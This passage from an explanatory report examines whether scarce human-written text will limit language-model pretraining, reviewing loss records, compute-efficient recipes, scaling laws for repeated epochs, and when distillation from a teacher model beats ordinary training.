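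Kaplan has three objections to using loss as a limit on AI development. First, loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. Second, a developer can shift it by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Third, a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Only the first objection matters for the data wall, because it means that a model's loss indicates the minimum it can do, not the maximum. A company stuck at a loss of 0.90 could still have built o3. According to the 2026 records, neither company chose to stay at that loss.

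McCandlish also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far fewer. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another user in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, adds that the largest models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

Whether runs of that size need more text than exists depends on how many tokens the developer uses per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 18 trillion tokens, less than a fifth of the roughly 100 trillion unique usable tokens. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of about 670 tokens per active parameter, the same run would need about 106 trillion, roughly the entire stock. Anthropic's low compute therefore leaves it with unused text only if it trains on far fewer tokens per parameter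 than DeepSeek does.

### Saving compute is not saving text

Better algorithms usually save compute, sometimes a great deal of it. Epoch AI defines software efficiency as reaching the same capability with less training compute. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026), Magic reported that its recipe matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about 50 times fewer operations, for about $500,000. A run ten times larger cost about $4 million and beat every open base model Magic tested. The scores below are in bits per byte, on text that Magic kept out of training.

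| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Magic, smaller run | Magic, larger run | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48-fold |
| Recent research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45-fold |
| Solutions to mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127-fold |

Magic designed the tests behind these results and has a commercial interest in promoting its recipe. But it removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, and an outside firm, Fireworks, checked the scores of the open models. Magic attributes the saving to dozens of changes in architecture, optimiser, training objective and choice of data, whose effects multiply.

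How much text the recipe saves is another matter. Training takes C = 6ND operations, so a 50-fold saving has to come from fewer active parameters, fewer tokens or some of each. Starting from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the two extremes are:

- A model with about 1 billion active parameters reads all 33 trillion tokens. This saves compute and no text.
- A model with 49 billion active parameters reads 0.66 trillion tokens. This saves 98% of the text.

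We can't tell which of these cases applies from the total number of operations. If careful selection produced the second case, it also saves less than it appears to, because the developer needs a far larger pool to pick the best 0.66 trillion tokens from, and the next 0.66 trillion will be worse.

DeepSeek's overtraining also accounts for part of the gap. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal dense model would reach the same loss as a dense model with 49 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens, using about a third of the training compute and a tenth of the text. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek's model is not dense, but it shows that a developer can save a great deal of text and training compute by accepting a model that takes more compute to run.

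Cheaper training can even bring the wall closer. Suppose the whole 50-fold saving came from cheaper processing of each token, and a developer spent it on a bigger run. Compute-optimal text grows as the square root of effective compute, so the run would need √50, or about 7.1 times, as much text. Demand would otherwise take 2.8 years to grow that much. Magic estimates that matching its larger run with DeepSeek's recipe would cost over $100 million, and notes that this ignores how much data exists. At Magic's prices, that is more than four times what DeepSeek's model would cost, so at DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to parameters, the run would need more than twice as much text as that model, or over 66 trillion tokens.

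Data-efficient methods often spend extra compute to get more out of each unique token, for example by rewriting pages or training on them repeatedly. This should suit a developer with plenty of compute and too little text, but it would make little sense for a startup like Magic that is short of chips.

### What the loss records leave out

The published curves don't show how much of the 2026 fall in pretraining loss came from more compute, better algorithms, more human text, synthetic text or distillation. If OpenAI added trillions of tokens of checked solutions from its reasoning models to its corpus, some of the fall came indirectly from reinforcement learning. If it bought large private archives of code, some came from new human text, and the fall is evidence that progress still depends on new text.

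Outside experiments don't settle how much of the progress comes from data and how much from algorithms. Patel and Han's comparison of data and training recipes credits data with most of the gain, but its budgets were about a million times smaller than those of frontier runs. The answer can change with the size of the run. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with a hypothetical mixture-of-experts design that might save 1.1-fold on compute at 10^20 operations and fourfold at 10^25. Small experiments would then underestimate the contribution of algorithms.

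The other weakness is that OpenAI measured loss on code. Models can produce and check code more easily than any other text, so a company's loss on code could keep falling even after it ran out of good prose. Newer models may also have trained on a larger share of code, which lowers loss on code without making the model better at anything else. And if earlier models wrote some of the test code, newer models that trained on similar output would predict it easily.

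Ivanov's data is partly reassuring. He measured the open models' losses on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and got nearly the same answer with each. But his models differ more than a hundredfold in size, and larger models predict everything better, so the three losses were likely to correlate strongly in any case. The correlation doesn't show that a single company's losses on prose and code fell together in 2026.

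Magic's results suggest that gains in data efficiency need not be equal across subjects. Compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its recipe saved 120-fold on computer science papers, 48-fold on engineering, 29-fold on physics and 21-fold on mathematics. That is an almost sixfold difference within technical writing alone. Magic set out to build a model for coding and AI research, and a test on code alone would not have shown that it gave lower priority to subjects such as local news and facts about notable people.

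### What disclosure would settle it

Companies could answer the question without publishing their recipes. For each base model, they could report the number of pretraining operations, unique human-written tokens and synthetic tokens, and the average number of passes. Alongside the code figure, they could report loss, in bits per byte, on newly written prose in several fields.

Two experiments would show directly whether text limits progress. In the first, a company uses its newest recipe to train a model on its 2023 corpus. Suppose the old recipe and old corpus give a loss of 0.90, the new recipe with the old corpus gives 0.80, and the new recipe with the new corpus gives 0.76. Then 0.10 of the 0.14 improvement, or 71%, did not depend on the new text. In the second, the company trains the same network twice for the same number of tokens, but the second time with half as many unique tokens.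 If the loss hardly changes, the company is not yet short of text. Both experiments should include prose as well as code, and the training runs should be as close to full size as possible.

Companies have reasons to resist. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence on how fast its research is speeding up, then redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The make-up of a training corpus is probably just as sensitive. However, Kaplan also proposes that outside auditors work inside the companies to verify their measurements. An auditor with that access could run the second experiment and publish the change in loss from halving the text without revealing what the text was.

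## How much a model gains from reading the same text again

Researchers have run many small tests in which they train one model on a body of text once and an identical model on part of that text several times, then compare the losses. No leading company has published such a test. People disagree about how soon scarce text will slow scaling, partly because they disagree about what these tests imply for large models. If a repeated token is nearly as good as a new one, the data wall is years further away.

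The 2028 forecast already assumes that repetition multiplies the effective supply of text by two to five. Without that gain, unique text would run short around the start of 2027. If models learned as much from each of 16 readings as from new text, the supply would last until about 2031.

### The four-epoch rule

Until 2023 most developers trained their language models on each document once, and some researchers advised against doing more. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested that advice with more than 400 training runs, on models of 10 million to about 9 billion parameters. At a fixed compute budget, they trained some models on less unique text, repeated several times. Their largest model read 44 billion unique tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that read 178 billion tokens once.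 By the corrected scaling formula, the model that repeated its text would have reached the same loss by reading about 3.4 times as much unique text once.

Later readings were worth less. The team fitted their value with a decaying curve, in which U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs:

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/15)))

Training for two epochs on the same text is equivalent to training once on 1.97 times as much unique text. Four epochs are equivalent to 3.7 times as much, and sixteen to 10.5 times. The equivalent never exceeds 16 times, however many epochs are used.

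That curve levels off but never turns down, whereas real models eventually get worse with more repetition. A model that trains on the same pages too often memorises them, so its loss on those pages keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), models trained on fixed samples of FineWeb did best after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then got worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same decline in models trained for 44 epochs, and their formula badly underestimated those models' losses.

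### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition directly. They trained 175 models with 23 million to 361 million parameters on web text, using 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and 1 to 16 epochs. For each model size, they used runs that read every token once to draw a curve of loss against unique text. They then looked up each repeated run's loss on that curve to find U_eq, the amount of unique text that would have given the same loss in one reading. The value of a repeated token is

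η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

where D is the total number of tokens the model read, so D − U counts the repeated ones. If repeated tokens are as good as new ones, η is 1. If they are worthless, it is 0.

In one test, a model with 59 million parameters read 25 billion tokens twice and reached the same loss as a model that read 46.2 billion tokens once. The 25 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth 21.2 billion new ones, so η was 0.85. This estimate is imprecise. Normal variation between runs can change the loss by 0.002 bits per byte, which is enough to put η anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

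At every training budget in the main set of runs, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as the same amount of new text. Later epochs were worth less, and their value fell fastest in models with little training per parameter. At 5 tokens per parameter, η, the value of a repeated token relative to a new one, fell from about 0.9 after two epochs to zero or below after eight. At 300 tokens per parameter, it fell only to about 0.65. Because η is an average over all the repeated tokens, the last epoch is worth less than η.

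Chai and Xiong call the number of epochs at which η drops to one half the critical epoch count. It hardly depended on model size, and they fitted it with

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

The formula gives 2.7 × 2.05, or about 5.5 epochs, at 20 tokens per parameter and 2.7 × 3.93, or about 10.6, at 300. The measured counts were 4.0 to 5.3 for budgets up to 20 tokens per parameter and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300, so the formula slightly overestimates at the low end. The count rises with the budget because, as a model trains on more tokens per parameter, the harm from repetition shrinks even faster than the gain from more text of any kind.

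Repetition therefore offsets part of the extra demand for text from overtraining. With the same compute, a run at 300 tokens per parameter reads about 3.9 times as many tokens as a run at 20. But it can read each token about 1.9 times as often before repeats fall to half value, so it needs only about twice as many unique tokens. Overtraining this much brings the wall forward by about one year instead of two.

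### Why larger models seemed to tolerate less repetition

To measure the cost of repetition, Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with a run of the same length on entirely new text. The extra loss depended on a single quantity, which they call z:

z = (R − 1) × N / U

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte

N is the total number of parameters, so z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a model trained for four epochs has 5 unique tokens per parameter, which gives z = 3/5 = 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.012. Eight epochs at the same budget give z = 7/2.5 = 2.8 and an extra loss of about 0.061. At 300 training tokens per parameter, four epochs add less than 0.001 to the loss.

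If the corpus stays the same while the network grows, z grows with it. Chai and Xiong trained eight models on the same billion tokens. The three smallest, with up to 59 million parameters, showed no clear deterioration even after 64 epochs. The other five had a clear best point:

| Parameters | Unique tokens per parameter | Epochs at the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 7.9 | 15.3 |
| 252 million | 4.0 | 7.9 |
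| 511 million | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 billion | 0.5 | 3.6 |

The pattern disappeared when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size. Seven models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, all did best on web text at about four epochs. In a third experiment, Chai and Xiong gave every model 20 training tokens per parameter and drew half of them from a subset that the model read eight times. On web text, the largest model lost about a third less from this repetition than the smallest did.

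These results explain why earlier papers seemed to contradict each other. Muennighoff and colleagues found that four epochs did almost no harm in a test with z near 0.6, where the formula predicts only about 0.01 bits per byte of extra loss. Xue and colleagues reported in 2023 that repetition hurt larger models more, but they held the corpus fixed, so z rose with model size. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating a small subset of the data many times damaged models.

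A company can keep training its models for four or five epochs as they grow if its text grows with them. At the data wall the text is fixed, so the company has to cut the number of epochs as it enlarges the network.

### The best model for a fixed corpus

A developer with a fixed corpus and growing compute must divide the new compute between a larger network and more epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) advised putting slightly more of it into epochs. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) traced that advice to how the 2023 team had fitted its constants. The team took its constants for single-epoch training from DeepMind's published runs, but these explained only 71% of the variation in its own single-epoch results. Constants refitted to the team's own runs explained 99% and reversed the advice, favouring larger models and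 fewer epochs.

Lovelace and colleagues' formula counts repeated tokens as if they were new and then adds a separate penalty for memorisation. In its simplest form, the penalty is a constant times z. That version explained 95% of the variation in their multi-epoch runs, compared with 58% for the 2023 approach. Their fuller version lets the penalty grow faster than the number of epochs, and they used it to choose a model size and number of epochs for several compute budgets. These are the results for a corpus of 500 million unique tokens:

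| Training operations | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 | 700 million | 5 | 18.5 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |
| 3 × 10^19 | 5 billion | 2 | 18.2 |

At the middle compute budget, the model chosen with the 2023 formula had 950 million parameters, trained for seven epochs and reached a perplexity of 19.3. The model in the last row did worse than the one before it, even though its training run used 50% more compute. With ordinary training settings, a fixed corpus has a best model size, and using more compute to train a larger model gives worse results.

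Chai and Xiong found the same kind of limit at smaller sizes. By their formula, the best model for 500 million unique tokens has 164 million parameters and makes 5.3 passes over the text, while the best for a billion tokens has 297 million parameters and makes 5.6 passes. They recommend increasing model size and the number of passes together up to that point. The two teams disagree about the limit partly because Chai and Xiong's calculation covers only models with at least 5 training tokens per parameter, whereas Lovelace and colleagues' 2.2-billion-parameter model had 0.7. The teams also used different training settings, and strong regularisation, which discourages memorisation, raises the limit.

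Chai and Xiong's best models have roughly one parameter for every three unique tokens. At that ratio, 100 trillion unique usable tokens correspond to a dense model of about 30 trillion parameters that reads the text about five and a half times. Training it would take about 10^29 operations, some 100 times as many as GPT-6 Astra took. If the largest runs keep growing 4.3-fold a year, they would reach that size around the end of 2029. At 300 tokens per parameter, a run would reach its critical epoch count on the same text at about 2 × 10^28 operations, about a year sooner. Both estimates are extrapolated from experiments on a corpus 100,000 times smaller, so they are rough guides at best.

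### Whether the gain survives at full scale

The most pessimistic estimate comes from *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, whose researchers trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters. Their formula gives each corpus a ceiling on how much new text its repeats can replace:

ceiling, as a multiple of the corpus = e^10.93 × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

At 20 unique tokens per parameter, repetition can add the equivalent of at most about 4.0 times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters and 2.1 times for one with 3 billion. For a model with a trillion parameters, the limit is about 0.2 times. If that held, repetition could give it the equivalent of at most 20% more text, which covers about three months of growth in demand.

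Chai and Xiong found the opposite: the value of repeats rose with training tokens per parameter and hardly changed with model size. They argue that inferring η from a fitted formula is unreliable, because where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss greatly changes the inferred amount of text. This type of formula also assumes that repeats never leave a model worse than if it had read the text once, but 21 of the 80 repeated runs in which they could check this did end up worse. A formula with a separate penalty fitted all 175 runs to within about 3%, compared with 13% for this type. The two teams used different regularisation, which could account for some of the disagreement.

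The largest direct test supports Chai and Xiong. Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model on about 5 unique tokens per parameter. The ceiling formula predicts that four epochs would be worth about 2.7 times the unique text, but the model's loss implied about 3.4 times. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has more than five times as many active parameters as that model, and frontier models may be larger still.

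The *Bridging* experiments settle one practical worry, that repetition could lower a model's loss without making the model more useful. Benchmark scores had the same relationship to validation loss whether the model was trained on new, repeated or rewritten text.

The same team compared rereading with training on rewrites by the small model SmolLM2. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, models below about 50 million parameters gained more from rewrites, while those above about 190 million gained more from rereading. This seems to conflict with Roberts and colleagues' result, in which rewrites clearly helped a 3-billion-parameter student. But their student had fewer than two unique tokens per parameter, and the *Bridging* formula also gives rewriting its highest value when text is scarce.

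### Which text to repeat, and how

Developers often repeat a small, good collection within a much larger body of web text, but rarely repeat a whole corpus equally. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice subject by subject. Each model trained on more than 100 tokens per parameter. The unique text on one subject equalled between a fortieth and a tenth of that total. The model read this text one to seven times, and web pages read once filled the rest.

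Loss was lowest after 5 to 6 readings on mathematics, 4 to 5 on code, and 3 to 4 on Wikipedia and medical text. The best number of readings rose slightly with model size, as one would expect from Chai and Xiong's results when the amount of text grows with the model. The size of the collection made almost no difference.

Those counts show when another reading helps more than extra web pages do, which is easier than matching new text on the same subject. Reading mathematics four times was almost as good as reading new mathematics, but results for Wikipedia were clearly worse beyond two readings. One plausible reason is that mathematics problems share methods, so a model can keep practising them on old problems, whereas much of the value of a new encyclopaedia article lies in facts that no old article contains.

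Chai and Xiong trained a small model on one source at a time and got a different ranking, with repetition doing the most harm on predictable text. After 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that the subjects with the lowest loss could be repeated the most before the model got worse. Mixing in fresh web text may have protected their models. They also kept the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) high until the end, and in their own tests, lowering it early made the damage start after fewer readings. Until someone compares the two set-ups directly, a developer can't safely assume that either ranking applies to another set-up.

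The order of repeats matters more than the differences between subjects in either study. When Chai and Xiong's models read each block of text several times in a row instead of once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, almost 40 times the increase from four well-spaced epochs at 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting the same words into different tokens on each reading raised the loss slightly at four epochs but lowered it by 0.154 bits per byte at sixteen.

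Accidental repetition can also be wasteful. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) tested models that drew a tenth of their training tokens from a small repeated set, and varied how often each document appeared. A medium-sized set repeated many times did more damage than a tiny set repeated even more often or a large one repeated a few times. At the largest scale tested, the worst case wasted about a third of the compute.

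Some developers now plan for repetition from the start. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, one with 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for each token, and one with 6 billion, of which 0.6 billion are active. In the first stage of pretraining, both read 570 billion unique tokens of high-quality web text four times, or 2.28 trillion tokens in all. The team did this because it had earlier found that repeating good text could beat a single pass over a larger but poorer corpus. By Chai and Xiong's formula, the repetition should have added less than 0.002 bits per byte to the loss, even counting all 20 billion parameters, because there was so much unique text per parameter.

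### Molecules, DNA and crystals

The largest gains from repeated data come from outside language. In *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining*, Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues (2026) trained models on molecules written as strings of characters, on DNA sequences and on text files describing crystals. New data in these fields is often hard to get, because chemists have to make and test compounds and a single crystal simulation can take hours on a supercomputer. The established recipes needed up to 56 times as much unique data to match the team's results on molecules, and up to 24 times as much on DNA and crystals.

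The first of the recipe's two main parts, snapshot ensembling, gets many models out of one training run by dividing the run into 64 cycles. Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which pushes the model away from its previous solution, and ends with a low one, after which the software saves a copy. The final prediction is the average of the copies' predictions. On 20 million unique tokens of molecular data, single copies levelled off at a loss of about 0.600 and the averaged prediction reached 0.5935, compared with 0.6095 for carefully tuned ordinary repetition.

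The second part, looped depth, sends the data through the same group of layers two or three times. The molecular model has 12 distinct blocks of layers but applies 32 blocks to each token. This adds computation without adding parameters that could memorise the data, so in Chai and Xiong's terms N, and therefore z, stays the same. In the team's tests on molecules, these two parts produced most of the gain. Training each cycle partly on the previous copy's predictions, a form of self-distillation, helped most when data was scarcest.

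There is little reason to expect multipliers of 24 and 56 to carry over to the text used to train large language models, where they would cover 4.6 and 5.8 years of growth in demand. The training sets here are tiny by comparison, so the baselines have much more to gain from better use of each token. The averaged prediction also requires running all 64 saved copies, which would be far too expensive for a widely used chatbot unless the developer distilled them into one model.

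### How many years repetition covers

If a model reads its text R times, its data multiplier is 1 + (R − 1) × η, where η is the average value of a repeat relative to the first reading. In Chai and Xiong's runs on a billion unique tokens, η after four epochs was 0.81 for the 59-million-parameter model and 0.59 for the billion-parameter one. Four epochs were equivalent to 1 + 3 × 0.81 = 3.4 times as much unique text for the smaller model and 2.8 times for the larger one. The next table converts these and the other estimates into years, assuming demand doubles every year.

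| Case | Epochs | Data multiplier | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 million parameters, 17 unique tokens per parameter | 4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 billion parameters, 1 unique token per parameter | 4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 8.7 billion parameters, 5 unique tokens per parameter | 4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Critical count at 20 training tokens per parameter | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Critical count at 300 training tokens per parameter | 10.6 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
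| *Bridging* formula, extended to a trillion parameters | Any number | At most 1.2 | 0.3 |

Except in the last two rows, these multipliers are close to 3.2, the middle of the range Villalobos and colleagues assumed when they estimated the stock of text. The experiments therefore support the 2028 date but don't postpone it. Only heavily overtrained models might push the date back, by up to about 0.9 years, and those models need more text to begin with.

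Most developers have not yet used much of this gain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read its corpus about once, and Beam read its unique tokens 1.7 times on average. If the results of the small experiments hold at full scale, either model could train on roughly two to three times as many tokens before needing much new text. If the *Bridging* formula is right about large models, they could train on almost no additional tokens before needing it.

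## When learning from a teacher model beats learning from text

Repeated passes over the same text train a model on the same targets each time. Logit distillation gives the student richer targets, so it can learn more from a single pass. Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, provide the best measurements of how much more. They studied when a developer who already has a good model should train the next one on that model's predictions instead of on text alone.

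### How the team tested distillation

The models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of C4, a public collection of English web pages. Each teacher trained on one part of C4 and its students on another. The students learned only from the teacher's predictions, not from the true next token. The team measured each student's loss on real text.

Three sets of runs separated the influences on that loss:

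- Six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters taught students of many sizes at fixed compute budgets, which showed the effect of the student's size and text.
- Four students of 198 million to 1.82 billion parameters, each with about 20 tokens per parameter, learned from teachers of varying size and training length, which showed the effect of the teacher.
- Ten teachers taught students of five sizes, each with at least four different amounts of text, to cover as wide a range as possible.

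The team fitted one formula to 697 results, and it predicted the measured losses to within about 1%. But 1% of a loss of 2.3 is 0.023, which is about as large as some of the differences between distillation and ordinary training that the formula is used to find.

### The distillation scaling law

The formula adds a penalty to the teacher's loss:

L_S = L_T + G × M

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. M depends only on the student:

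M = (A/N_S^a + B/D_S^b)^g

N_S is the student's number of parameters and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. M works like the two penalties in the compute-optimal formula and shrinks as either number grows. G measures how hard this teacher is for this student to imitate:

G = L_T^(−c) × (1 + (L_T / (d × L_own))^(1/f))^(−h × f)

L_own is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are constants that the team fitted. The ratio in the brackets compares the teacher's loss with L_own. If the teacher is much weaker than the student would have been on its own, G is small and the student ends up close to the teacher's loss. If the teacher is much stronger, the bracket is close to 1 and G is roughly L_T^(−c), which keeps growing as the teacher improves. The constant d sets the point of transition between these two cases.

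The formula leaves out the teacher's size and training text because only the teacher's loss mattered. When the team plotted the students' losses against the losses of teachers with very different sizes and amounts of training text, the results followed one smooth curve. A small teacher trained on a lot of text is therefore as useful as a large one trained on less if they have the same loss, and the small one takes less compute to run.

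The formula adds only positive terms to the teacher's loss, so it can't describe a student that beats its teacher. Yet when the teacher had 2.72 billion parameters or fewer, larger students with enough compute reached a lower loss than their teacher. With still more text, their loss rose again towards the teacher's, presumably because they had also learned to copy its mistakes.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

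Past a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. In the formula, a stronger teacher has a lower loss, L_T, but a higher penalty, G. With invented numbers, a teacher with a loss of 2.4 and a penalty of 0.20 gives a student loss of 2.60. A teacher at 2.2 with a penalty of 0.30 gives 2.50, and one at 2.0 with a penalty of 0.55 gives 2.55, so the middle teacher is best for this student.

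Busbridge and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple mathematical setting. Suppose the truth consists of four patterns, each of strength 1. The squares of the strengths in a teacher's answer can sum to at most 1, and a student has room for only the first pattern.

- A small teacher that knows only the first pattern reproduces it at full strength. It misses the other three, so its squared error is 3. The student copies it and also has an error of 3.
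- A large teacher knows all four patterns but has to spread its strength over them, at 0.5 each. Its error is only 4 × 0.5² = 1. The student copies the first pattern at half strength, so its error is 0.5² + 3 = 3.25.

Some of the better teacher's ability lay in things the student could not learn, and it taught the learnable part less well. The team found the same pattern in small neural networks trained on a lookup puzzle that mixed easy and hard cases. As the teacher grew, students first improved and then got worse. Giving a large teacher more training data had the same effect, so size itself is not the cause. The results for language models were less clear, but the gap between the student's and teacher's predictions grew steadily as the teacher improved, and the students had the most trouble where the teacher was most confident.

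Developers therefore have to match the teacher to the student's size. As the student gets larger, the best teacher for it has a steadily lower loss. An earlier study found that the best teacher's size is a roughly constant multiple of the student's, but Busbridge and colleagues show that this holds only when the teachers are compute-optimal.

### What a teacher costs

Distillation also takes compute that ordinary training does not. The total is roughly

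C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T is the teacher's size and D_T is the number of tokens it trained on. The first term trains the student. The second runs the teacher over the student's text to get its probabilities, and the third trains the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues use a slightly more exact count, but this one is close enough to show the proportions.

Take a student with 10 billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens, and a compute-optimal teacher with 50 billion parameters that also read a trillion. Ordinary training of the student takes 6 × 10^22 operations. The cost of distillation depends on which parts of the teacher's bill the developer has to pay:

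| What the developer pays for | Operations | Multiple of ordinary training | Best kind of teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student's training | 6.0 × 10^22 | 1.0 | Any with the right loss |
| Also the teacher's probabilities | 1.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 | Small and heavily overtrained |
| Also the teacher's training, but not its probabilities | 3.6 × 10^23 | 6.0 | Compute-optimal |
| Everything, for a single student | 4.6 × 10^23 | 7.7 | Compute-optimal on small budgets, overtrained on large ones |

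In the third case, the developer saves the probabilities and reuses them for many students. Saving all of them is impractical, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a trillion-token text would need 10^17 probabilities, or 200 petabytes at two bytes each. A developer would instead keep only the few highest probabilities at each position. But when Busbridge and colleagues kept only the single most likely token, the students became overconfident, and training them on more text made this worse.

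The table assumes that the distilled student reads as much text as the ordinary one, but it usually needs less. If distillation halves the text the student needs, the developer who pays for the probabilities breaks even when

(6 × N_S + 2 × N_T) × D/2 = 6 × N_S × D

which gives N_T = 3 × N_S. A larger teacher takes more compute than it saves. A developer who is short of text and has chips to spare might accept that.

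### When distillation wins

If the compute used to train the teacher is not counted, distillation gives a lower loss than ordinary training on the same modest amount of text. In runs with 20 tokens per parameter, the 198-million-parameter student reached a lower loss with every teacher than with ordinary training. The 1.82-billion-parameter student did so only with teachers trained on 10^21 operations, the largest of the four compute budgets, because stronger students need stronger teachers to benefit from distillation.

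With enough text, ordinary training catches up with learning from a teacher and then overtakes it, because a teacher can speed up learning but cannot add parameters to the student. Under the corrected compute-optimal formula, a 10-billion-parameter model has a size penalty of 0.16 regardless of how much text it trains on. Its text penalty is 0.15 at 200 billion tokens, 0.07 at 2 trillion and 0.03 at 20 trillion. At 20 trillion tokens, even a perfect teacher could therefore reduce the loss by only 0.03, and an imperfect one adds errors of its own. By Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a student with unlimited text matches the loss of ordinary training only with exactly the right teacher, and does worse than ordinary training with any other.

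Larger students need more text to approach their performance limit, so ordinary training takes more compute to catch up with distillation. This means distillation outperforms ordinary training over a wider range of compute budgets for large students than for small ones.

Distillation saves a moderate amount of text. To reach a loss of 2.4, a 500-million-parameter student needed about two-thirds as many tokens under distillation as under ordinary training, and about three-quarters of the compute. To reach 2.2, a 10-billion-parameter student needed about half of each. Busbridge and colleagues report these figures for the case where the developer also trains the teacher, but they also find that this case never saves anything, so the figures probably belong to a case where the teacher already exists. The token savings correspond to data multipliers of 1.5 and 2, or 0.6 and 1.0 years of growth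 in demand. As the target loss approaches the student's limit, the savings shrink, and distillation eventually becomes less efficient than ordinary training. The team suggests starting with distillation and switching to ordinary training partway through, but did not test this.

Training a teacher to produce only one student is not worthwhile. Ordinary training gave a lower loss at all but very large compute budgets, where the two methods gave the same loss. Busbridge and colleagues think this should be expected, because otherwise training a second model first would beat training directly on the text. A teacher is worth training if it will be used to train several students, or if the company will also sell access to it.

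These results cover only logit distillation on one web collection, C4. The team expects sequence distillation to behave similarly but did not test it. C4 is also poor training data for reasoning, and most of the models scored close to chance on tests of mathematics and academic knowledge, so only loss separates them well.

### Why this does not settle the question of scarcity

The results suggest that more text can make distillation unnecessary, but a developer at the data wall has no new text to add. If that developer keeps enlarging the network, each enlargement moves it further into the range where a good teacher helps. For example, a developer with only 20 trillion tokens and a network well past a trillion parameters has more to gain from a teacher than from a larger network, because the penalty from limited text is by then larger than the penalty from limited network size.

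The difficulty is getting such a teacher. In these experiments, the teachers had been trained on text that the students had not, and they passed on some of its content through their probabilities. The same happened when a model trained on more text rewrote web pages for one trained on less. If a developer has 100 trillion unique tokens and trains the teacher on half and the student on the other half, the student benefits from all 100 trillion, but so would a model trained on all of them directly. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the teacher's tokens along with the student's, ordinary training needed fewer tokens than distillation.

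The form of distillation that uses the least compute increases the demand for text. If producing the teacher's probabilities counts toward the compute budget, a developer wants a small teacher with a low loss, which requires overtraining it. In the team's automated search, the best settings used the largest teacher training set allowed, 10^17 tokens, which is about a thousand times the roughly 100 trillion unique usable tokens that exist. Nobody could train on that much unique text, but the result shows that the savings in training the student depend on training the teacher on a lot of text.

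The experiments leave open one way distillation could help when new text runs out. If only the teacher's loss matters, it makes no difference whether the teacher reached that loss with more text or more compute. A developer with spare compute could therefore train a larger teacher, or an ensemble of such teachers, on the same pages as the student. Busbridge and colleagues made their comparisons at equal compute with mostly new text, so they didn't test the case of a company with spare compute and no new text. They also kept the teacher's text separate from the student's, so their results don't show what happens when both train on the same pages.

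Work on images gives some reason to expect distillation to compare better with ordinary training when a model trains repeatedly on limited data. An earlier study of image classifiers found that distillation works best when the student trains for a very long time, but Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training works better over long runs unless the teacher is chosen perfectly. They are not sure why the results disagree, but one difference they list is that the image models went over a small dataset many times.

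### Large teachers and cheap products

Companies mostly use distillation to make cheaper models. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that leading laboratories "routinely distill their own models" into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, NVIDIA's Minitron and Apple's models as families where distillation during pretraining beat ordinary training, but they also cite a 2024 study that found the opposite.

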